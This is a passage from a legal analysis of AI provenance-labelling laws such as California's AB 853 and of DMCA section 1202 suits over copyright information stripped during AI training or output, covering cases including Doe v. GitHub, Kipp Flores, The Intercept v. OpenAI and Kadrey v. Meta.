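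The second complaint reflects how images circulate. A platform may show a picture from a news site, which got it from an agency that had already cropped it. If the credential no longer matches the picture, the platform needs to know whether it must repair the record, display it as broken or leave it alone. The letter warns of higher costs for manufacturers and consumers but does not estimate them.

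The legislature had already conceded a good deal by then, as the final text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) shows.

| Industry objection | AB 853 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Standards are still developing | The ban on stripping protects only data that follows widely adopted specifications |
| Companies need more time | Duties start in 2027 for platforms and 2028 for device makers |
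| Some requirements are impractical | The ban on stripping and the device rules apply only as far as technically feasible |
| Devices sold to businesses have different uses | No exemption |
| Liability for embedded or later modified content is unclear | No specific rule |

The bill's 17 July 2025 version still included the proposed ban on removal tools, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators must have dropped the ban in the last amendments, which BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* (2025) dates to 5 September. In its letter, TechNet thanked the bill's author for the later start dates, but it won no further changes. The Senate passed the bill 30–6 on 11 September, and the Assembly approved the amendments 60–4 the next day.

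Some of the cuts made the privacy problem worse. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the May 2025 version would have required camera makers to tell users about provenance settings when they first record something, and to show an indicator whenever a device adds provenance data. The final act includes neither duty, though WITNESS's filmmaker needed this kind of warning.

The industry gained more in 2026, when SB 1000 relaxed several duties of AI companies. According to the California Legislature's June 2026 analysis, TechNet moved to "support if amended" but still wanted an exemption for business uses. The act's exception for minor modifications, such as cropping, does not help platforms, because it concerns when an AI company must add a mark, not when a platform may strip one.

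Cost is a reasonable objection to a ban that makes no allowance for it. The objection is weaker against California's ban, which covers only large platforms and has a feasibility limit, than against the COPIED Act's platform ban, which has no feasibility limit.

### False assurance

If people learn that AI pictures carry marks and that the law forbids removing them, they may assume that any picture without a mark is real. Josh Becker, who wrote California's 2024 act, acknowledged part of this problem in a 2026 statement included in the June analysis. He said that visible labels "create a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic".

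When most AI-generated pictures are marked, viewers are right to trust unmarked pictures more, but not to assume that all of them are real. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 realistic pictures are real and 500 are AI-generated. If none is marked, a viewer who picks one at random has a 50% chance of seeing a fake. If 450 of the AI-generated pictures have marks that survive, only 50 of the 550 unmarked pictures are fake, or about 9%. Those 50 are likely to include the most harmful fakes, because people who plan to deceive have the most reason to avoid marks. The 9% average is therefore a poor guide to whether a shocking unmarked picture that appears the night before an election is real.

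As more cameras add signed records, real footage from an old phone may look suspicious because it has none. WITNESS says that people dismissing real footage of atrocities as fake is a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. Real pictures can also carry false marks. California's committee staff explained in April 2025 that someone can feed a genuine photograph into an AI system and get it back unchanged except for an AI watermark. AB 853 has no express exception for stripping false data, so it could protect a mark that discredits a true picture. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the specifications of C2PA, the standard behind the marks, fall short.

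Supporters of a ban can reply that the solution is to explain marks better, since making it lawful to strip them would only add to the number of unmarked fakes. SB 1000 responded to the problem by dropping the requirement to offer visible labels. Hidden marks are less likely to teach people a crude rule, but they inform fewer people. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which sponsored AB 853, objected to the change, saying that visible labels are still the easiest way for a consumer to learn where content came from.

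### Which objections a narrower law would meet

A ban that applied only to people who intend to deceive would protect the witness and the careless editor, and also the satirist if the law made clear that a joke is not a deception. An exemption for personal data, including names in signatures, would let platforms delete a photographer's coordinates or a filmmaker's name. An exception for correcting false data would let people remove the forged watermark.

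However, requiring intent to deceive would also excuse the platform in case A, whose software drops metadata from every upload without anyone meaning to mislead. Such automatic loss is a main reason for having a platform rule. Legislators could require intent from individuals, hold large platforms to a standard of technical feasibility, and apply the personal data exemption to both. The COPIED Act requires intent from individuals, but its platform ban lacks both the feasibility limit and the exemption.

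Even careful drafting would not resolve other objections. Platforms would have to pay for software that preserves records when images are resized or cropped. Governments could still identify people by combining data that seems harmless in a single file, and visible labels would still face challenges as compelled speech. Exemptions also would not change what viewers infer from a missing mark, since many AI pictures never had one.

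## Whether AI training or AI output removes copyright information

Section 1202(b) applies only if someone has removed or altered CMI. This is easy to establish in an ordinary dispute, where the original picture has a credit and the later copy does not. It is harder in suits against AI developers, because a missing photographer's name on a generated picture does not show that anyone removed it.

Plaintiffs have offered two theories of when the removal happens. Under the output theory, it happens when a model reproduces a work without the name or licence terms that came with it. Under the input theory, it happens earlier, when a company copies works for training and its software discards the copyright management information. Anyone can look for evidence of the output theory by prompting a model and checking for missing credits, but evidence of the input theory lies in data processing that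 outsiders seldom see.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the output theory in *Doe v. GitHub*, at least as the programmers in that case argued it. The court did not decide whether the input theory is sound.

### How trial judges came to require identical copies

Judge Jon Tigar, who heard *Doe v. GitHub* in California, at first let the programmers' section 1202 claims proceed. In May 2023 he thought their complaint supported an inference that the companies had deliberately designed Copilot to omit CMI from any licensed code it reproduced. The companies then pressed an argument he had not yet resolved, that section 1202(b) covers only identical copies. The programmers' amended complaint supported this argument by describing Copilot's output as often a verbatim copy, but adding that "even more often it is a modification".

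Tigar accepted the companies' argument in January 2024. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he relied on earlier trial court rulings that had rejected claims over similar but not identical works, including one from Hawaii about an architect's drawings. He distinguished the two decisions the programmers cited. In one, nobody disputed that the defendant had copied a file exactly, and the other was about whether certain terms in a program counted as CMI.

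The programmers had tested Copilot by giving it the opening lines of their own code. In one test, they alleged, the rest of the code matched the original except for a few "cosmetic" differences in word choice. In another, Copilot allegedly reproduced the next part of the program verbatim. Tigar addressed the modified examples but not the verbatim one, although a rule about identical copies seemingly could cover it. Perhaps he thought that a matching fragment is not an identical copy of a whole file, but he did not say so.

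Judge Tigar let the programmers amend their complaint again, but in mid-2024 he dismissed the section 1202 claims again because the new version still did not plausibly allege identical copies (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). The programmers' contract claims for breach of their open-source licences survived. On 27 September 2024 he allowed an immediate appeal on whether section 1202 claims require identical copies. This was among the first AI questions to reach an appeals court in this way (Sinatra, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, 2024).

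Judge William Orrick applied the same requirement to images in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Illustrators had sued Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies over image generators trained on their work. Their first complaint had conceded that an image generated from a text prompt was unlikely to closely match any particular training image. In August 2024, Orrick followed Tigar and dismissed their section 1202 claims for good, but let their main infringement claims continue.

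The requirement that a copy be identical is harder to meet for images than for code. A short passage of code can match another character for character because there are only so many sensible ways to write it. An image generator produces millions of pixels and will almost never reproduce a photograph exactly, even when any viewer would recognise the photograph in the output. If courts had kept the requirement, the output theory would have been nearly useless to photographers and illustrators.

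### What the appeals court decided in *Doe v. GitHub*

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled on 16 September 2026. It agreed with the programmers on standing, the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury, but ruled against them on everything else.

Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, wrote for a three-judge panel that the programmers could sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. In the trial court, three of the five had also won the right to seek damages because they could show that Copilot had reproduced their code. The companies objected that these programmers had manufactured their own injury by entering the prompts. Tigar, the trial judge, replied that an injury can count even if the plaintiff incurs it willingly.

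On the main issue, Miller agreed with Tigar that the programmers had no claim, but gave a different reason. He wrote that their own allegations showed that Copilot does not remove CMI from a copy of an existing work, but creates new works "that never contained that information". As he summarised the complaint, Copilot found statistical patterns in billions of lines of public code and uses them to predict the most likely continuation of whatever a programmer types. On that description, Copilot never deletes a licence notice from a file.

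The ruling therefore makes the claim depend on what happened to the CMI rather than on a comparison between two works. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the court's requirement that plaintiffs allege "that defendants removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works". Alleging that a similar or derivative work lacks the CMI is not enough without facts showing that someone removed or altered it. According to CCIA, the court also recognised that a resemblance between two works can be circumstantial evidence of removal.

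A slight difference between the original and the copy without CMI no longer automatically defeats a claim, but an exact match is no longer enough to sustain a claim about AI output. The programmers lost even though they alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code and gave examples that they called "essentially verbatim".

That goes further than the proposal by Bersh, who would have made developers of language models liable only for exact matches. Bersh also reads section 1202 differently, describing it as a requirement that anyone who copies a work must copy its CMI too. That description is hard to reconcile with Miller's opinion, because Miller treats the section as a ban on removing CMI rather than a duty to copy it.

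The companies had wanted this broader ruling. At the February 2026 hearing, according to Courthouse News, their lawyer urged the judges not to "fix half the problem" by addressing only identicality. She also asked them to tell lower courts that the section creates no right of attribution, a point she said the programmers conceded.

The programmers also tried to argue the input theory on appeal, but the court held that they had forfeited it by not raising it properly in time. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. Because the court did not reject the theory on its merits, other plaintiffs can still argue it, even in California.

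Some of the winning side's supporters have described the result too broadly. CCIA claimed in its headline that the Ninth Circuit "saves AI training", but the court declined to consider the argument about training. Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers. That description is fairer because, at least in the western states, people who write their own code or draw their own pictures now have a clear answer to a claim that they should have credited a work theirs resembles.

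The ruling also depends on the programmers' description of Copilot as a system that predicts likely code. Another plaintiff might allege that a model stores particular works in its parameters in retrievable form, and that the stored version is a copy without CMI. Miller's opinion does not obviously rule out this claim. But the plaintiff would still have to show when the CMI was removed, which would probably have been during preparation of the training data.

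### The retyped poem in *Kipp Flores*

Less than four weeks before the GitHub ruling, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had addressed the meaning of "remove" in a case about house plans. Kipp Flores Architects had licensed its plans, which carried a copyright notice, to a developer. The licence required the developer to include the notice whenever it displayed the firm's work. Two graphics companies then produced marketing floorplans and digital pictures of the houses without the notice, and the developer and related companies used them to advertise. The architects sued under section 1202(b) and for infringement.

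In *Kipp Flores Architects, L.L.C. v. AMH Creekside Development, L.L.C.* (2026), the court upheld the dismissal of the section 1202 claims. Judge Don Willett consulted several dictionaries and found that every definition of "remove" assumes the thing was there beforehand. The notice was on the plans the architects had sent out and, as far as the complaint showed, it was still there. It had never been on the new floorplans and pictures, so nobody could have removed it from them.

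Willett also rejected the idea that the two copies must be identical. In his view, the statute concerns what someone has done to the CMI. If the other conditions are met, a person who removed it is liable "whether or not the accused copy is identical" to the one that had the CMI.

The architects replied that this reading would make the law pointless, because a plagiarist who cut the copyright notice off the bottom of a printed poem would be liable, but one who retyped the poem without the notice would not. Willett answered that both would be liable, because reproducing everything except the CMI "removes CMI just as surely as erasing it does". The floorplans were different, he said, because they did not reproduce any part of the copies that had carried the notice and were in an entirely different medium. He declined to say how much of a work someone must reproduce before leaving out the CMI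 counts as removing it.

The architects also relied on their licence, which declared that publishing their work without the notice would violate the DMCA. Willett held that private parties cannot decide by contract what a federal statute means. They can agree on a duty to give credit, but the remedy for breaching it is a contract claim. A photographer can therefore require a credit in her licence and sue a customer who leaves it out, but without the fixed damages available under section 1202. The GitHub programmers likewise have only their contract claims left.

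The dismissal stands, but Willett's explanation for it is one judge's view, which courts in Texas are free to ignore. Of the other two judges, Catharina Haynes agreed with the outcome but did not join his opinion. Andrew Oldham dissented because he thought the court had no jurisdiction over the appeal, and he did not address section 1202. The passage about the poem carries even less weight, because Willett did not need it to decide a case about floorplans. Miller's opinion in *GitHub*, by contrast, binds federal trial courts throughout the Ninth Circuit.

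### Is a verbatim AI output more like the poem or the floorplan?

ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright suits, reads the two rulings as agreeing that removal means taking CMI off an existing copy. The rulings do agree about new works that merely resemble old ones, but they may differ on AI output that repeats a work word for word.

Willett's two examples are harder to reconcile than he suggests. When someone retypes a poem, the notice stays on the original page, just as the architects' notice stayed on their plans. The newly typed page and the floorplans never had a notice, so on a literal reading of "remove", neither the typist nor the graphics companies removed anything. The two cases differ in how much of the marked copy reappears in the new one. Distinguishing them therefore still requires comparing the two works, although the comparison is looser than Tigar's.

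By that measure, a verbatim output is like the retyped poem. If Copilot repeats a programmer's file in full but leaves out the CMI, here the name and licence, the effect on the programmer and on anyone who later finds the code is the same as if a person had copied it that way.

Miller's approach depends more on how the copy is made. A typist works from a page with a notice on it and leaves the notice out. Copilot, as the complaint describes it, does not work from such a page when it answers a prompt, so its output is more like a new drawing. But having a marked original cannot be the only difference between the poem and the floorplans, because the graphics companies had received the architects' marked plans and, according to Willett, still did not remove anything.

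Relying on process alone is awkward when someone memorises the poem and writes it out a week later without the notice. That person has no marked copy to hand either, yet it would be strange to treat them differently from someone who typed with the page on the desk. A defender of the Ninth Circuit's ruling could reply that infringement law already covers people who reproduce whole poems, and that section 1202 should not become a second infringement claim with higher minimum damages. This seems a reasonable answer where the owner has registered the work, but less so where the owner has not, because section 1202 may then be the only practical claim.

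| | Identicality requirement (Tigar, Orrick) | Ninth Circuit in *GitHub* | Willett in *Kipp Flores* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone retypes a whole poem without its notice | Can be removal | Not settled | Removal |
| Someone draws a floorplan from marked plans and adds no notice | Not removal | Not removal | Not removal |
| An AI model reproduces a work exactly, without its CMI | Can be removal | Not removal, unless other facts show that CMI came off an existing copy | Probably removal, by the logic of the poem |
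| An AI model produces a near match | Not removal | Not removal, but the resemblance can be evidence | Left open |

The difference in the third row is not yet a conflict between two appeals courts, because Willett's view is not the law of the Fifth Circuit. It could become one if a later panel of that court adopts his reasoning in a case about AI.

### The near match from the image generator

In case C, the model's uncredited picture nearly matches the photographer's, so her section 1202 claim would fail under the identicality requirement.

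In California she would probably still lose if she could show only the resemblance and the missing name. Her claim requires that someone removed her name from an existing copy, and the developer's model did not do that when it answered the user's prompt. The resemblance could still support an allegation that someone copied the photograph and discarded her name before training, because it is hard to explain how the model produced the same boats in the same positions unless it had trained on her photograph. Her claim would then depend on the input theory, and in case B the dataset company discarded the name, not the developer.

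She might do better in Texas if a judge there found Willett persuasive. Her photograph and the output are both still pictures, unlike the plans and floorplans, and almost everything in her photograph reappears in the output. It should not matter that her name was in the file's header and in a line under the picture instead of in the pixels, since the poem's notice was also separate from the poem. But Willett's example involved a complete reproduction, and it is unclear whether he would say the same about a picture with different clouds.

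Either way, she may have an ordinary infringement claim if she has registered the photograph, although the developer could argue fair use. The architects in *Kipp Flores* could also still pursue infringement, because the court revived claims that the trial judge had dismissed.

### What The Intercept alleged about training data

The input theory avoids most of these difficulties because it concerns copies that certainly had CMI at some point. Its best-known test is a suit that The Intercept, a news site, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in February 2024. The Intercept sued only under section 1202, not for infringement.

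The Intercept's complaint was about how OpenAI turned web pages into training text. A news page contains menus, advertisements, the author's name and a copyright notice as well as the article, so a developer who wants clean text has to separate the article from the rest. The Intercept alleged that OpenAI did this with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, in a way that left out authors' names and copyright notices, so the model learned from articles that no longer showed who wrote or owned them.

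In November 2024 Judge Jed Rakoff let The Intercept's claim that OpenAI had removed CMI go forward, and he published his reasons in February 2025. The Intercept had made removal plausible by identifying particular software, explaining what it did to a web page and giving grounds for thinking that its articles were in the training data. It did not have to show that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles exactly, because the alleged removal happened before ChatGPT existed.

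Rakoff dismissed the claim that OpenAI had distributed stripped copies. Section 1202(b) has a separate ban on distributing such copies, which a company does not break if it keeps its training data to itself. The Intercept suspected that OpenAI and Microsoft had shared copies with each other, but its complaint gave no concrete facts to support this. Rakoff also dismissed the claims against Microsoft because there was little to suggest that Microsoft had removed anything itself.

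He ruled only that the removal claim was plausible enough to proceed. OpenAI could still dispute what its software did, what it knew and whether the law permitted it. Trial judges in New York have disagreed about such cases. One dismissed a similar suit by the news site Raw Story for lack of a concrete injury, but another allowed a removal claim in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* in December 2025 (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*).

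### Does extraction remove anything?

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *GitHub* does not defeat The Intercept's theory and may help it. A web page that OpenAI downloads is an existing copy of a protected work, with the author's name on it. If software then deletes the name from that copy, that deletion is what Miller said a plaintiff must allege.

A developer could reply that extraction software does not delete anything. It reads the downloaded page and writes a new file containing only the article. The page stays unchanged until someone discards it, and the new file never had a name in it. This argument succeeded for the floorplans and for Copilot's output.

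The reply is much weaker here, because the new file reproduces the article word for word and leaves out the name, as the typist in Willett's example does with the poem. A court that accepted the reply would have to hold that deleting a byline from a file is removal but saving the file again without the byline is not. Computers usually "delete" things by writing a new version, so hardly any digital stripping would then count as removal. This may be why Willett was unwilling to excuse the typist. His reasoning is not binding, but it is likely to be most useful to plaintiffs on this point.

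The timing of the loss could matter more. Some scrapers save whole pages and sort through them later, while others download only the part they want. If a scraper never downloaded the byline, the developer never had a copy that included it, and a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that copying selectively from someone else's website is a form of removal. The poem example suggests that it is, since the typist also copies selectively from someone else's page, but the Ninth Circuit's emphasis on existing copies leaves room for doubt.

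Plaintiffs usually cannot tell which of these things happened. The Intercept could name the extraction tools it believed OpenAI had used, but later plaintiffs have much less information when developers no longer disclose their methods. A judge may dismiss a claim before the plaintiff gets access to the company's records.

### Austin Beaulier's suits over 3D models

The input theory has also been used in suits over visual art. In 2026 Austin Beaulier, a 3D artist from Los Angeles, filed separate suits against NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Roblox. By the count of ChatGPT Is Eating the World, they were the 94th to 97th copyright suits against AI companies. Beaulier had published his 3D models under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work on certain conditions, normally including credit. He alleges that each company removed the CMI for his models in Objaverse-XL, a very large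 public dataset of 3D objects.

Beaulier's position partly resembles that of the GitHub programmers. He had already given the public permission to copy his work, so his complaint is mainly about the missing credit. This makes section 1202 more attractive to him than an infringement claim. But a defendant can argue that copying allowed by the licence is not infringement, so removing the CMI helped nobody to infringe. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on whether leaving out the credit ended the permission.

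A California judge dismissed the suit against Meta but allowed Beaulier to amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The dismissal leaves open whether the theory could still succeed. Roblox has also asked for dismissal.

Beaulier has to connect each company to a particular act of removal, which is harder than it was for The Intercept because several parties handle a dataset like Objaverse-XL. Its compilers gather the objects, other people may convert or filter them, and a company then trains a model on the result. Each defendant can say that the credits were removed before it received the data, or that they were still there and its own software did not remove them. A company that only receives stripped works and trains on them has not removed CMI, and it does not break the ban on distribution unless it passes the works on.

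### The photograph in the training dataset

In case B, the photographer's image file had a copyright notice and licence terms in its header. The dataset company downloaded a copy containing that information, and its software then produced a version without it and kept that version. This is a strong case of removal on any of the approaches above. The pixels are the same, so even a judge who required identical copies should accept it. The photographer's claim concerns the copy that the company made, so it does not help the company that the notice is still intact in the file on her website.

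Her claim based on the credit line is more doubtful, because the line is text on the web page and not part of the image file. If the company saved the whole page and later extracted the picture, it had a copy of the credit line and discarded it. If its software requested only the image file, the company never had the line and could cite *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, where the missing information was also outside the images. She would do better to rely on the header fields, because she can more easily show what happened to them by comparing her file with the one in the dataset.

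She also has proof of distribution, which The Intercept lacked. The company gave the stripped photograph to a developer, so it may have broken the separate ban on distributing copies that it knows have had their CMI removed. The developer would be harder to hold liable, because it did not remove her name and training a model on the photograph is not the same as distributing it. If the developer had deleted the header instead of the company's software, their positions on removal would be reversed.

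The company is still liable only if it also knew, or had reason to know, that losing the information would help or hide infringement. If a court found that the training was fair use, the company could also cite the *Kadrey v. Meta* ruling, which protects fair users from section 1202 claims. But the photographer's case that her CMI was removed is much stronger against the dataset company than against the developer whose model later produced a near match.

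## What the remover must know, and who can sue

To win a case under section 1202(b), a photographer must prove both that someone removed her name and what the remover knew about the missing information and about copyright infringement. Lawyers call this double knowledge requirement "double scienter". A federal court will hear her claim only if she also has standing, meaning that she has suffered a concrete injury or faces a real risk of one. The knowledge and standing requirements have stopped several suits in which nobody seriously doubted that the CMI had been removed.

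### The double knowledge requirement, step by step

Suppose a website saves the lightning photograph without the photographer's name. A court would ask three questions about the removal:

1. Did the website act without authority from the photographer or the law?
2. Did it remove the name intentionally? An accident is not enough, and neither is carelessness.
3. Did it know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that removing the name would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement?

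If the website only passed on a copy that someone else had stripped, the photographer must show that the website knew her name had been removed without authority. Showing that it should have noticed is not enough. The more lenient "reasonable grounds" standard applies only to knowledge about infringement, and only in civil suits.

The four verbs in the third question cover different kinds of help. A website could induce infringement by offering the picture, without the photographer's name, as free for anyone to use. It could facilitate infringement by supplying the picture to a printer that rejects files carrying somebody else's copyright notice. It could conceal infringement by deleting the name that the photographer would have searched for. In each example, the missing name helps cause or hide an infringement, and this link is what photographers most often fail to prove.

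### Why the photographers lost in *Stevens* and won in *Mango*

In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (9th Cir. 2018), two photographers had taken pictures of houses for estate agents, who uploaded them to property listing services that ran on CoreLogic's software. The software made resized copies without the metadata, which could include the photographer's name and copyright notice.

The photographers argued that a picture without this metadata is easier to copy undetected. The court answered that this is true whenever anyone removes CMI, so accepting the argument would make the knowledge requirement meaningless. A plaintiff does not have to identify a specific future infringement, but she must offer evidence that infringement is a likely result of the removal and that the defendant knew this or had reason to know it, for example because removal had led to infringement before.

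The photographers had no such evidence. Their testimony indicated that they had not used metadata to prevent or detect infringement, and a determined infringer could have deleted it anyway.

*Mango v. BuzzFeed*, decided in 2020 by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, concerned a portrait of a man involved in a lawsuit. Gregory Mango, a freelance photographer, had licensed the portrait to the *New York Post*, which printed his name beside it. A BuzzFeed reporter used it in an article without a licence and credited it to the man's law firm. BuzzFeed accepted that it had infringed Mango's copyright but denied that it had broken section 1202, arguing that the section requires knowledge that the missing credit will lead to infringement by someone else.

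The court disagreed because the statute refers to "an infringement", which can be the defendant's own, and the false credit helped hide BuzzFeed's lack of permission. The courts inferred from the reporter's experience as a journalist that he knew both that he needed permission and that crediting the law firm would suggest he had it. Mango received $5,000 for the section 1202 violation and $3,750 for the infringement itself.

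The two cases differ because Mango could point to an infringement that had happened and explain how the missing credit helped to conceal it, whereas the photographers in *Stevens* could only say that infringement might follow. Software removed the CMI in one case and a person did in the other, but that difference is not decisive. A company could program its software to delete names from pictures it has stolen, and an editor could delete a credit by hand from a picture the magazine has licensed, with no reason to think that anyone will infringe.

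Photographers can still lose CMI claims in New York after *Mango*. In February 2026 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a photographer's CMI claims against the picture library Shutterstock but revived his infringement claims, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Revives Photographer's Shutterstock Suit For DMCA Safe Harbor Questions* (2026).

Case A, in which a platform's software drops all the lightning photograph's metadata, closely resembles *Stevens*. The photographer uploaded the picture herself, so the platform probably has a license to display it and no infringement of its own to conceal. Its terms of use may also authorize it to alter the file. Strangers can download the stripped copy and misuse it, but the Ninth Circuit has held that this general possibility is not enough for liability.

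She could strengthen her claim by sending the platform examples. Suppose she shows it twenty advertisements that use downloaded copies of her pictures, along with messages from the advertisers saying they checked the files, found no owner and assumed the pictures were free to use. If the platform then changes nothing, it has reason to know what its software does to her, though few photographers will have evidence that good.

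### What a general practice shows about intent

Companies usually strip provenance information with software that treats millions of files alike, which makes it hard to say whether they "intentionally" removed any particular name.

The Fifth Circuit touched on this problem on 27 August 2026 in *Emmerich Newspapers v. Particle Media*. Emmerich, which publishes newspapers in Mississippi, objected to how Particle Media's NewsBreak app displayed its work, as Bloomberg Law's *News App Copyright Appeal Has Court Doubting Embed Shield* (2026) reported after the June hearing. Most of the appeal concerned the right to display a work publicly, but Emmerich also argued that web addresses are CMI, the claim EFF and the library associations had opposed.

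Tushnet (2026) reports in *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test* that the court suggested web addresses could be CMI. That fits the statute, whose definition of CMI includes links to information such as a work's title and author. An article's address usually leads to a page that names both, and often contains words from the headline. But the court recognised that such claims would often need expensive fact-finding and would raise a separate question about whether the removal was intentional.

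Tushnet, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case on behalf of copyright scholars, goes further. She thinks a company that drops web addresses as a general practice should not be liable merely because some of them are CMI. She compares this to earlier cases in which courts rejected claims over software that strips photo metadata.

Her position makes sense where the practice has an ordinary technical purpose. A program that deletes every header to save space does not single out copyright notices, and its programmer may never have thought about them. Oddly, this makes a company that strips everything look more innocent than one that strips a single name. But liability under section 1202(b) depends on what the remover knew, and the scale of the removal matters mainly as evidence of that knowledge.

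A general practice can also be evidence of intent, as the suit by The Intercept shows. According to Judge Jed Rakoff's opinion on FindLaw, the news site alleged that Dragnet, one of OpenAI's two extraction programs, cannot extract authors and titles. The other, Newspaper, can, but OpenAI allegedly chose not to use that feature because it "desired consistency with the Dragnet extractions". If that is true, someone at OpenAI knew that names could be kept and decided to leave them out of every article.

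The Intercept also had to connect the removal to infringement. Rakoff let the claim proceed on the theory that missing credits could help ChatGPT's users infringe, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) explains. Someone who receives a passage with no author or copyright notice has less reason to suspect that sharing it is unlawful. This theory is more specific than the argument in *Stevens* because it identifies who might infringe and why the missing name would matter to them. The Intercept would still need evidence at a later stage that OpenAI had reason to expect the removal to have this effect.

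| | Was the removal intentional? | Which infringement could it aid? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stevens* | Software dropped metadata from every picture it resized | None that the photographers could show was likely | Photographers lost |
| *Mango* | The reporter knew he had replaced the credit | BuzzFeed's own unlicensed use | Photographer won |
| Case A, the platform | Engineers chose software that drops all metadata | Possible misuse by strangers | Photographer would probably lose |
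| Case B, the dataset company | The company chose to keep only pixels and a description | Its own copying, unless that is fair use, and perhaps copying by users of the trained model | Photographer has a good claim unless the fair use defence succeeds |

### How fair use can defeat the claim

The dataset company in case B never asked the photographer's permission, so *Mango* seems to help her. The company's own copying would be the infringement, and deleting her name would help to hide it. But if the copying was fair use, the company had no infringement of its own to hide.

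Judge Vince Chhabria reasoned this way in *Kadrey v. Meta*. A group of authors had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books, which it had downloaded from online collections of pirated works. They also alleged that Meta had deleted copyright notices and similar text from the books before training. Chhabria let that claim go ahead in March 2025. He thought it was a reasonable inference, though not a strong one, that Meta had wanted to stop Llama from printing copyright notices and so revealing what it had been trained on.

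Three months later he ruled that Meta's training on these books was fair use, and then rejected the section 1202 claim. He reasoned that because the training was not infringement, Meta could not have deleted the notices to conceal an infringement. He also doubted that Congress meant to hold fair users liable under section 1202.

The inference is sound if the training is the only infringement the authors can point to, because lawful training leaves no infringement for the removal to conceal. But section 1202(b) refers to "an infringement", which could be something other than the defendant's own use.

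Even if the remover's own copying is lawful, somebody else may infringe later. Suppose a university copies 500 photographs for a research project that counts as fair use, deletes the photographers' names and posts the files on a public website. It may have every reason to expect that visitors will use the uncredited pictures in advertisements. The trial court in *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group* recognised this possibility in 2015 when it held that a fair user can still be liable. *Kadrey* does not really address it, because the plaintiffs' theory was about concealing Meta's own conduct.

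The defendant may also have committed a different infringement. A company might obtain pictures unlawfully, use them lawfully and delete the names so that nobody can trace where it got them. If a court treats the acquisition separately from the use, fair use of the pictures does not excuse the removal. Chhabria considered Meta's downloading together with its purpose of training, which left little room for this argument. He did leave open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

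Liability depends on what the remover knew or should have known when removing the CMI, but a court may not decide whether the use was fair until years later. A company might strip names because it expects to lose on fair use, and then win. Under Chhabria's approach, it is not liable because there was no infringement to conceal. The GitHub programmers' argument that the violation is complete on removal would support liability, though they would still need to show that the company had reasonable grounds to expect an infringement.

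*Kadrey* is one trial judge's ruling, and its fair use finding rested heavily on the plaintiffs' failure to produce evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. Chhabria said training on copyrighted works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. A photographer with evidence that an image generator has taken her customers could get a different ruling on fair use, which could also change the ruling on section 1202.

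The next important ruling is likely to come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a dozen or more combined suits against OpenAI. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. His decision will affect the section 1202 claims in those suits. If training was not fair use, the plaintiffs can argue under *Mango* that OpenAI's removal of names concealed its own infringement. If it was fair use, OpenAI can rely on *Kadrey*, and the plaintiffs will have to base those claims on infringement by ChatGPT's users instead.

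### Why Judge McMahon dismissed *Raw Story v. OpenAI*

Some publishers have tried to keep fair use out of the dispute by suing only under section 1202. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet did so in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had removed authors' names, titles and other CMI from thousands of their articles before training ChatGPT. Sookman (2024), a Canadian copyright lawyer, sees this as a tactical choice to avoid the harder arguments about whether training and output infringe copyright. Suing only under section 1202 made injury harder to show, because the publishers were not seeking compensation for the copying.

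Standing comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes. Congress can create a new legal right, but a person whose right has been violated still needs a concrete injury to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court said the harm must closely resemble one that courts have traditionally recognised. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue, since their harm resembled defamation. The rest could not sue over the false alerts, because these had stayed in the agency's files.

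Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the publishers' suit in November 2024. She found that they lacked standing to seek either damages for OpenAI's past conduct or an order barring the same conduct in future.

On damages, she found no actual harm from the removal. OpenAI might have taken the names off the articles, but the publishers had not shown that it then gave the stripped articles to anyone. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now*, she doubted that removing CMI "absent dissemination" resembles any harm that courts have traditionally recognised. On this view, a stripped article in OpenAI's training files was like an inaccurate alert in the credit agency's files.

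To support their request for a court order, the publishers said that ChatGPT might reproduce their articles without credit. McMahon said this "seems remote", given how much other material ChatGPT had been trained on. The publishers had figures on plagiarism by an earlier version, but she required them to plausibly allege a substantial risk from the current one.

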